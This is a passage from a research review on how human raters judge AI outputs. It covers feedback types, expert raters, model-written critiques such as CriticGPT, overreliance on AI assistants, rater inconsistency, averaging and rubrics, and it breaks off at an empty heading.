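Raters who trust the wrong cues need to learn how reliable each cue is, or to notice evidence they have been missing. Developers can train raters, hire subject experts, or give raters an AI assistant that criticises each answer. These measures often help, but usually less than one might hope, and an assistant can also lead raters into mistakes they would not have made alone.

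### What raters learn from feedback

Suppose the rater of technical answers still gives more weight to a confident tone than to a passing test. The developer could tell her after each score whether the answer was correct, which psychologists call outcome feedback. The developer could also show her how much weight she has been giving to tone and tests, which is cognitive feedback, or tell her how strongly each is related to correctness, which is task information.

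Karelaia and Hogarth compared these kinds of feedback across experiments in which people practised a judgment task for about 100 trials on average. They tracked G × R_s, the part of accuracy that depends on the person rather than the task. The last column of the table divides each gain by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the starting level.

| Feedback | Settings | G × R_s at the start | Gain | Share of possible gain |
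|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 55% |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Cognitive | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 54% |

Task information produced the largest gain, but the people who received it started lowest and so had the most room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth warn that these unequal starting levels make the raw gains hard to compare. As a share of the possible gain, task information did no better than no feedback.

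Their regressions, which adjust for the starting level and other differences between the experiments, are more favorable to task information. They show an extra gain of about 0.1 in G × R_s from task information and no reliable benefit from outcome or cognitive feedback. But the same kind of regression on accuracy itself (r_a) showed no significant effect of task information. The evidence therefore only slightly favors task information over the alternatives.

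Raters may learn so little from outcome feedback because single outcomes are misleading. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 confident answers were correct, so a rater who approves every confident answer will be told she was right most of the time. She would have to track the results for both confident and hesitant answers to discover that they are correct equally often.

Written guidelines are the most direct way to give raters task information, but many mainly define the scale, such as by saying that a 5 means correct and clear. The meta-analysis suggests that they should also explain how far each cue can be trusted. Even a partial correction would help. If the rater in the worked example halved the weight she gives to tone and stayed as consistent as before, her knowledge (G) would rise from 0.60 to 0.83 and her accuracy from 0.336 to 0.47. The developer has to measure the cues' validity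 before writing this advice and again after training the model, because training can make a valid cue uninformative.

Many developers also hold calibration rounds, in which raters score the same answers and discuss the differences. If the raters learn only how their scores or weights differ, they get something close to cognitive feedback and could agree on the wrong weights. A better round would use answers whose correctness is known and explain which evidence should have decided each case. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier experiments in which task information worked better when people also received one of the other kinds of feedback. All of this is inferred from older tasks, so a developer should check it on a sample of real ratings.

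Practice on the real task may help too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, after the same pool had gained experience. The comparison was not randomised, so the gain could partly reflect weaker workers leaving the pool. It also doesn't show whether the workers had learned to weigh cues better or become more consistent. In a separate test on harder sentences, offering double pay for at least 80% accuracy made no significant difference overall, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem.

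### Expert raters

The lens model studies give surprisingly little support for hiring experts, though it seems a more direct way to get knowledgeable raters. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 compared with 0.83), but they also faced less predictable tasks. After adjusting for this difference, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but weighted the cues no better and were no more accurate overall.

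This result probably understates what experts can contribute to AI ratings. In most of the experiments, people received the cues as a list of values, which they could read without expertise. A rater of technical answers may well need expertise to read cues such as the error message that only someone who knows the database can interpret. The experts' residual agreement (C) was also higher (0.17 compared with 0.03), so they may have been using evidence that the analysts had not recorded.

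Experienced raters can still miss flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT as they reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but language models caught many more of the bugs.

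McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why. The main reason was that the reviews were short and made few comments. The next was that contractors sometimes lacked specific knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and the last was that some bugs were very hard to spot. Better-matched experts would help most with the lack of knowledge. The short reviews look more like a failure to search the code thoroughly, which a checklist or an assistant might fix more cheaply.

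Few studies directly compare experts and non-experts on AI outputs with a known criterion, partly because researchers so often use expert opinion as the criterion. Jain and colleagues used fact-checkers' verdicts this way, although they also reviewed some of the verdicts by hand and found them very accurate. The practice is riskier where experts disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings, using the same questions as crowd workers. The experts mostly agreed, but the exceptions led the researchers to conclude that expert ratings should not count as ground truth.

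Experts also tend to disagree most on the hardest cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models at labelling texts. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time where the language models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the non-experts fell by a similar amount. This suggests that developers could use disagreement between models to cheaply find the cases where they need something firmer than one expert's opinion, although the study wasn't specifically about AI outputs.

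### How critiques work

A critique gives an ordinary rater some of an expert's knowledge. A language model reads the request and the answer and lists possible flaws, usually quoting the passage each one concerns. The rater checks each listed flaw against the answer, rejects the wrong ones, adds any she found herself and scores the answer. The method assumes that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding it, which is often true of bugs in code.

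Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested an early version of model-written critiques on summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique says the setting is a video game. The story ends by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve", so a rater who read to the end and knew the game could have seen the evidence for this.

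Raters given model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters without them. They also found 50% more of the flaws that people had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model, and these alone were about as many as unassisted raters found in total. This implies that assisted raters found only about half as many flaws on their own as unassisted raters did. Some of the flaws they didn't contribute would have duplicated the model's, but raters may also search less once they have a list, which would make them less likely to catch flaws that the model misses.

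McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. A critique can sound convincing and still be wrong, so they had each contractor insert a subtle bug into an AI-written program and describe it before comparing several critiques of the altered program. Because the contractor knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the critic.

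They could also adjust how much CriticGPT objected to. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more nitpicks and more bugs that don't exist.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in training answers that raters had marked as flawless. When contractors wrote their own critiques starting from a model's, they often deleted comments but less often added any. These human-model teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false reports.

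CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, and its error rates are now out of date, but false alarms remain a problem for its successors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. Combining several reviews can help. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a 2025 study of 1,000 proposed code changes found that this raised the F1 score, which rewards finding real problems and penalises false alarms, by up to 44%.

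False alarms are also a bigger burden when faults are rare. If a critic flags 80% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones, then in a batch of 100 patches, 10 of them faulty, it will flag 8 faulty patches and 27 sound ones. In McAleese and colleagues' two main tests of CriticGPT, all the code had known bugs, so the results don't show how reviewers would cope with such a batch.

### Better judgment or harsher scores

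The number of flaws raters find is a poor measure of whether a critique has improved their judgment, because raters who simply become harsher will also reject more faulty answers. The table gives an invented example in which a reviewer sees 100 sound patches and 100 faulty ones.

| Reviewer | Sound patches approved | Faulty patches rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 80 | 50 | 65% |
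| With a critique, only harsher | 60 | 72 | 66% |
| With a critique, better at telling them apart | 80 | 70 | 75% |

The harsher reviewer catches 44% more faulty patches than before, but her sensitivity (d′) has not changed, and she makes almost as many mistakes in total. If a study counted only the faults caught, this critique would score slightly higher than the critique that improved judgment.

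Much of the research on critiques has this weakness. Saunders and colleagues' main result is a count of flaws, and McAleese and colleagues compared written reviews, not scores. *ExCritique* (2026), a controlled study of an interactive tool for criticising AI-written explanations, found that people identified more problematic examples with it than with a baseline tool, even in a short, timed task. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many sound explanations they would also have marked down.

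*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a stricter measure, although its reviewers are language models. It checks whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and counts the errors the review fixed separately from those it introduced. A developer could apply the same measure to human raters by having them score each answer before and after reading the critique, then counting how many scores were corrected and how many became wrong.

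Greater agreement among raters is also weak evidence of success. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small feasibility study, four people rated work submitted to a machine learning conference on the basis of a shared AI critique. They gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the narrower spread could be chance. If the effect is real, we can't tell from the scores whether the critique corrected errors like those the reviewers made or replaced separate opinions with a shared one.

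A critique can make raters more accurate in several ways. It might change how much weight they give to something they already noticed, for instance by stating that a confident tone proves nothing. It might draw attention to evidence they missed, as with the summary of the Minecraft story. It can also supply subject knowledge. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program was supposed to open only the files in one folder, and it checked whether a file's path began with that folder's name. CriticGPT's critique described how a user could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. Raters could see the faulty line, but they needed some knowledge of security to recognize the problem.

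An expert with plenty of time would probably have found both flaws without help, so these critiques seem to improve raters' knowledge or attention without making the task more predictable. This is an inference from the examples, because neither study measured how much its critiques helped such experts.

### Relying too much on the assistant

Raters who see an AI assistant's verdict have to decide how much weight to give it. Jain and colleagues tested this with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, which was better than the crowd workers, but only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

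The researchers showed different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output and warned them that the output could be misleading. The table gives the workers' accuracy on those 280 sentences.

| What workers saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
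| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is implied by the other figures in its row. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. This is overreliance, in which people follow an assistant into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Bonuses did not reduce overreliance.

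The quotations seem to have done more than make workers more consistent. In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues combined several workers' verdicts on each sentence by majority vote, which cancels out much of their inconsistency. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences when workers saw quotations, compared with 71.3% in the earlier unassisted round. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before. Workers in every group could search the web, so the quotations probably showed them evidence that they could have found themselves but would have missed.

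In the later round, when workers had become more accurate, the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the full output, including the AI's confidence, now made workers significantly less accurate than those without assistance. A developer therefore can't assume from one test that an assistant will keep helping as raters improve.

An assistant can also raise accuracy without helping people catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was low, and showed them the model's two likeliest answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

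Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people mainly about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, but made no difference in detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the parts concerned a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

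In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with a language model that they knew was usually but not always right, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

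The participants did not simply defer to the model. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, but by only 2.2 when it was wrong. In 72 cases they reached the right answer although the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions.

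In a second experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, and some also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage. The models in both experiments are now old, and newer ones might contradict themselves less often, which would remove the clue that helped people most.

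### Questions before accepting a plan

Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they accept an AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

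One participant in a separate set of interviews had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question about assumptions led this person to return to a step of the plan that relied on information the AI had not been given. Much like a good critique, the question drew attention to evidence the reader had overlooked.

The results of the main experiment are less clear. People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. However, the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that imagined a step failing, not with the group that had no prompt. People who answered the assumptions question also rejected sound plans least often, though not significantly so, and there is no sign that the question merely made them harsher.

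A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, contradicts the first. In it, the odds of a correct verdict were less than half as high for people who answered the question about assumptions as for people with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). But this analysis reverses other results too. For example, it shows people as more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw data show they were less accurate on them. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts in the second analysis, in which case its result would favor the question about assumptions. Unless they confirm this, the experiment gives developers little reason to expect either question to work better than none.

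## How inconsistent raters are

Training, expertise and critiques mainly change what raters know or notice. A rater who weighs the evidence well can still score the same answer differently from one day to the next. How often this happens is hard to measure, because most rating data show only whether different people agree, not whether one person would score the same answer the same way again.

### Agreement and consistency

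Suppose two teams of two raters each choose the better answer in 100 pairs, then judge the same pairs again a week later. On the steady team, both raters repeat every choice, but they agree with each other in only 68 pairs because one judges by tone and the other by test results. On the unsteady team, both raters have the same lasting preferences, but each slips at random 20% of the time. They agree when both follow their preferences or both slip, which also happens in 0.80² + 0.20² = 68% of pairs.

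| Team | Agreement between the two raters | Agreement of each rater with herself |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 68% | 100% |
| Unsteady | 68% | 68% |

With only one round of ratings, an analyst would see the same 68% for both teams. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, can't distinguish the teams from one round either. Only the second round shows that the steady team has what Kahneman and his co-authors call stable pattern noise, while the unsteady team has occasion noise.

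### How reliability limits accuracy

For scores, test-retest reliability is the correlation between a rater's first and second scores for the same answers. As in the example of Maya and Tom, making a rater perfectly steady would divide her accuracy by the square root of her reliability. The result can't be higher than 1, so her current accuracy can't exceed that square root. If her reliability is 0.49, her accuracy can be 0.70 at most, however much she knows. A correlation doesn't show whether a rater became stricter overall between rounds, so *Contrastive ESA* instead reports the average gap in points between two rounds.

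Inconsistency similarly limits how often raters choose the better of two answers. A rater on the unsteady team will pick the better answer at most 80% of the time, even if her lasting preferences are always right. The limit is lower if, out of 100 pairs, she is sure about 36 and guesses on the other 64. She will still repeat about 68 of her choices, but she will be right on only about 68 pairs.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement among several raters who score the same answers. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the answers:

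ICC(2,1) = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_raters is level noise, which arises because some raters are more lenient than others. V_rest combines stable and passing pattern noise. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k raters, and it is always higher than the single-rater ICC when raters agree at all. *ChatGPT’s and Claude’s responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis* reports an ICC for ChatGPT's answers of 0.357 for one rater and 0.625 for the average. A developer who collects one rating per answer should use the single-rater figure.

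*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes a consistency check that takes less work because raters don't have to repeat any judgments. A rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C, but C to A, has contradicted herself within one session. Each set of three answers is a weak test, because someone who chooses at random produces such a cycle only a quarter of the time. A cycle can also appear because the rater switched criteria, for instance from grammar to fluency.

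### Judging the same answer twice

Few studies ask people to judge the same AI outputs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but with so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance.

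At most, the remaining 32% of judgments were reversed. Many of them may instead have changed to or from "about the same", which participants could also answer. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of AI answers, and in 63% of the disagreements between them, one person called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. If ties accounted for the same share of the changed judgments here, only about 9 of the 75 repeated judgments (12%) would be reversals.

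There is more evidence on moral choices, though not choices about AI outputs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. This implies they would reverse at most about 11% to 32% of their choices between two showings of the same scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient.

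Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the same person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Random slips would make the models differ by about the same amount whatever the gap, so some people's weights probably changed. A single regression across all the sessions would give such a person low consistency (R_s), even if they applied each set of weights steadily.

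Raters may be more consistent when they judge against an explicit standard. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers compared six chatbots' answers to nine clinical questions with medical guidelines. Each reviewer's agreement with themselves ranged from a kappa of 0.70 to 1.0, and their agreement with each other ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine questions, but for five of the six chatbots both reviewers agreed more with themselves than with each other.

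### Text and speech

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared ratings of written and spoken AI answers. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. One group read the answers and another heard them in a synthetic voice. Across both groups, 94 people scored answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number.

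| Reliability | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, ICC(2,1) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average of about nine raters, ICC(2,k) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The differences between text and audio could be due to chance. In both formats, less than a third of the variance in individual scores came from differences between the answers. The study can't show how much of the rest came from raters being inconsistent, because no rater scored the same answer twice.

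The two groups' averages favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. The averages were highly reliable across all 200 answers partly because both answers were good for some prompts and both were poor for others, but picking a winner depends on the often small difference within a pair. Noise explains only part of this disagreement, since Broukhim and colleagues also found that the format changed people's preferences by different amounts for different prompts.

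Raters were especially unreliable when two answers were close. When an AI rater found little difference between the answers, one person's rating matched the whole panel's winner only 49% to 52% of the time. When it found a large difference, the match rate was 76% to 78%.

### Removing inconsistent raters

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not reflect real preferences. They studied two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from this dataset flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and moves the mean rating by 13.2 points.

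Details in their appendix suggest the effects are smaller. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 requests (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% seems to be roughly the sum of these two percentages.

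Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to infer inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of her scores of the same size

The researchers take a low ratio as a sign that a rater has stable preferences. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests, which they take as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent.

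This measure can count real differences between requests as inconsistency. Suppose that five requests about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of harm, and would give the same scores again. Another scores them 75, 60, 70, 80 and 65, with no relation to harm. The variances are 800 and 50. If random sets have a variance of 800 for both raters, their ratios are 1 and 0.06. A developer who removed raters with high ratios would lose the first rater, who was careful, and keep the second, who was careless.

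The problem probably affects the real results. Li and colleagues chose requests at 11 levels of harm, and ratings broadly followed the intended levels (a correlation of 0.59). In Ghafouri and colleagues' model of the ratios, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variance, and differences between raters for only about 11%.

The scale's upper limit might also explain why the supposedly inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores. Strict raters may score everything in a serious theme near 100, so their scores vary little. The choice of raters affects the verdicts, but without repeated requests or a criterion to check the ratings against, we can't tell whether filtering made the verdicts more reliable or more accurate.

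PRISM provides more direct evidence. In its ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their large gaps, so the cases show that such swings occur, but not how often.

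### Why judgments change

Some raters may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that people answered without having an opinion, and another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content of each exchange.

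Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifty people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected.

This fits the idea that people form preferences on the spot, but they may also have trusted the page without checking it. Some people's explanations matched their original choice, so they remembered at least some of their reasons. Wu did not measure whether people would make the same choice again.

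Wording can also change a score. PluriHarms contains two requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app, one mentioning a security researcher and the other a student of security testing. Their average scores were almost equal (48 and 49), but 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Gaps this large were more common for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but the averages for those requests differed by 15 points, so people may have seen a real difference in harm.

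The order of the answers had a smaller effect. In the study of text and speech, people scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher. If a rater sees the same pair in opposite orders, this bias will look like inconsistency even though it is steady.

There is little evidence on rater fatigue. Average scores in the same study did not drift over 20 trials, but tired raters could score more erratically while keeping the same average. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated 90 chatbot conversations in three batches, and their agreement was 0.81 after the first batch and 0.77 overall. Regular check-ins may have prevented a larger drop.

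Time pressure is an even more speculative explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues say that it encourages snap judgments, but they did not test this. Keswani and colleagues found that choices were less stable when responses were slower, probably because hard choices take longer. This finding doesn't show what a time limit would do.

### When a passing state becomes a shared error

A bad mood that affects one rater for an afternoon mostly adds noise. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain how such states could instead cause a systematic error. Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters whose work has left them distressed, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more consoling answer. That answer's overall share of votes rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 percentage points. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions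 won't remove the shift.

This can happen even if each rater's state is independent of the others', as long as the states push judgments in the same direction. Correlation between raters causes a separate problem, because people who share an employer, a schedule and distressing material provide less independent information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group correlate 0.10, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters:

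1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.10) ≈ 48

The correlation doesn't make the average shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to estimate precisely.

In the lens model, a rater's temporary state lowers that rater's consistency. A lasting state that many raters share acts more like a wrong weight on a cue, so it would lower their knowledge (G). A retest might not reveal this effect if the raters were in the same state both times.

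Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and did not test it on any ratings. Their figures are illustrative, and most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. They predict that raters exposed to more distressing content will increasingly favor unconditional validation, but only companies with detailed rater records could check this. They propose a pilot that would measure emotional style in three versions of one open language model. This could validate the measures but not show that raters' states caused any difference. A more direct test would have raters judge the same pairs of answers before and after working on distressing material, and compare the changes with those of raters who had done neutral work.

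## Averaging, rubrics and reward models

A developer can make ratings more consistent without changing the raters. The developer can average several people's scores, or have raters fill in a rubric, a list of specific points to check, and combine the results with a formula. The developer can also fit a statistical model to the raters' judgments and use its scores in place of theirs. All three methods reduce random error. But if the raters all give the same quality too much or too little weight, averaging and modelling will preserve that error, and a badly written rubric can add another.

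### Averaging several raters

Suppose that k raters give the cues the same weights and that their remaining errors are independent. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1, the weighted sum of the cues accounts for R_s² of that variance and the errors for 1 − R_s². Averaging leaves the weighted sum unchanged, because every rater has the same one, but the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to (1 − R_s²)/k. The consistency of the average is the square root of the share of its variance that comes from the weighted sum:

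R_s(k) = √(R_s² / (R_s² + (1 − R_s²)/k))

The table applies this to the rater from the worked example, whose knowledge (G) is 0.60 and whose task predictability (R_e) is 0.80.

| Raters averaged | Consistency | Accuracy | Chance of ranking two answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.336 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.389 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.437 | 64% |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.470 | 66% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.480 | 66% |

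Averaging five raters achieves 70% of the possible gain. The average cannot pass 0.48 however many raters are added, because they all trust a confident tone and averaging does not remove a shared bias. Their errors are therefore not independent. If they were, a majority vote of five raters who each ranked 61% of pairs correctly would be right 70% of the time.

Averaging can improve knowledge when raters err in different directions. Suppose one rater gives tone a weight of 0.56 and another, who distrusts confident answers, gives it −0.56. The average of their scores gives tone no weight and has an accuracy of 0.51. It is more accurate than the average of any number of raters who make the same mistake.

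Real raters fall in between. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who used 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Averaging all 29 judgments raised accuracy from the typical clinician's 0.28 to 0.35. It raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but knowledge only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the clinicians seem to have shared most of their weighting mistakes.

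For 29 raters with independent errors, the formula predicts a consistency of 0.99, not 0.89. The clinicians probably also shared a way of using the scales that a weighted sum can't express. Part of this shared method was valid, because residual agreement (C) rose from 0.08 to 0.13.

Results from forecasting tournaments are similar. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use the BIN model, which divides forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Some of that gain may come from cancelling opposite weights, which the model also counts as noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and extracted more information. But a market needs outcomes to settle bets, so a developer could use one only for answers that someone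 will eventually check.

### Scoring the items and combining them

With a rubric, the rater scores each item, such as whether the answer includes a passing test, and then someone combines the item scores into a verdict. If the rater does this in her head, she can still weight the items differently from one day to the next, whereas a formula combines them the same way every time.

The case for using a formula to combine evidence is that people are much better at noticing evidence than at combining it. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors coded features of the biopsies and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded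 did predict survival.

The choice of formula determines whether a rubric improves knowledge as well as consistency. Suppose the rater from the worked example scores tests and tone without error. Three formulas for combining her scores are all perfectly consistent but differ in accuracy. A formula that copies her own weights has an accuracy of 0.48, one with equal weights has 0.57, and one that counts only the tests has 0.80.

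Some formulas use no weights. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every item and higher on at least one. This rule can't give too much weight to the wrong item, but it also can't rank two answers when one has the better test and the other has the clearer wording. Huynh and colleagues found that such conservative rules tended to lower agreement between people and language models.

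The item scores can be unreliable too. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scoring students' written answers reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 items in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. The paper suggests summing the item scores to place an answer at an overall level. Summing makes sense if the items' errors are independent, for the same reason that averaging raters does.

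### Rubrics compared with direct choices

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with direct choices between two answers in *JudgmentBench*. They instructed a language model to write answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers scored the answers to some tasks with expert-written rubrics and chose the better answer in each pair for other tasks.

| Measure | Rubric | Direct choice |
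|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54% | 67% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The second row makes the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels within a task. Pooling 17 choices usually gives the right order when 67% of choices are right, but accuracy improves much more slowly with pooling when only 54% are right.

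The rubrics seem to have missed most of the differences between the answers rather than rewarded the wrong ones. In about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons, the two answers received the same number of points. In the rest, the better answer received more points more often than the worse one did. A consistent formula can't make up for items that hardly distinguish the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether other rubrics would have done better.

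The lawyers' direct choices may also have relied on length, an unreliable sign of quality. The higher-quality answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which a rewritten version of the lower-quality answer was the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. If this share applied to all the comparisons, only about 56% of choices would favor the better answer without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54%. But a longer legal answer may cover more of the relevant exceptions, so some of the preference for length was probably justified.

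Good item scores can also produce a poor overall score if they are combined badly. When Yang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.4 as a grader, better answers earned more points for their content but lost them through deductions. Leaving out the deductions made the model's rankings substantially more accurate but made little difference for the lawyers.

### When the rubric is wrong

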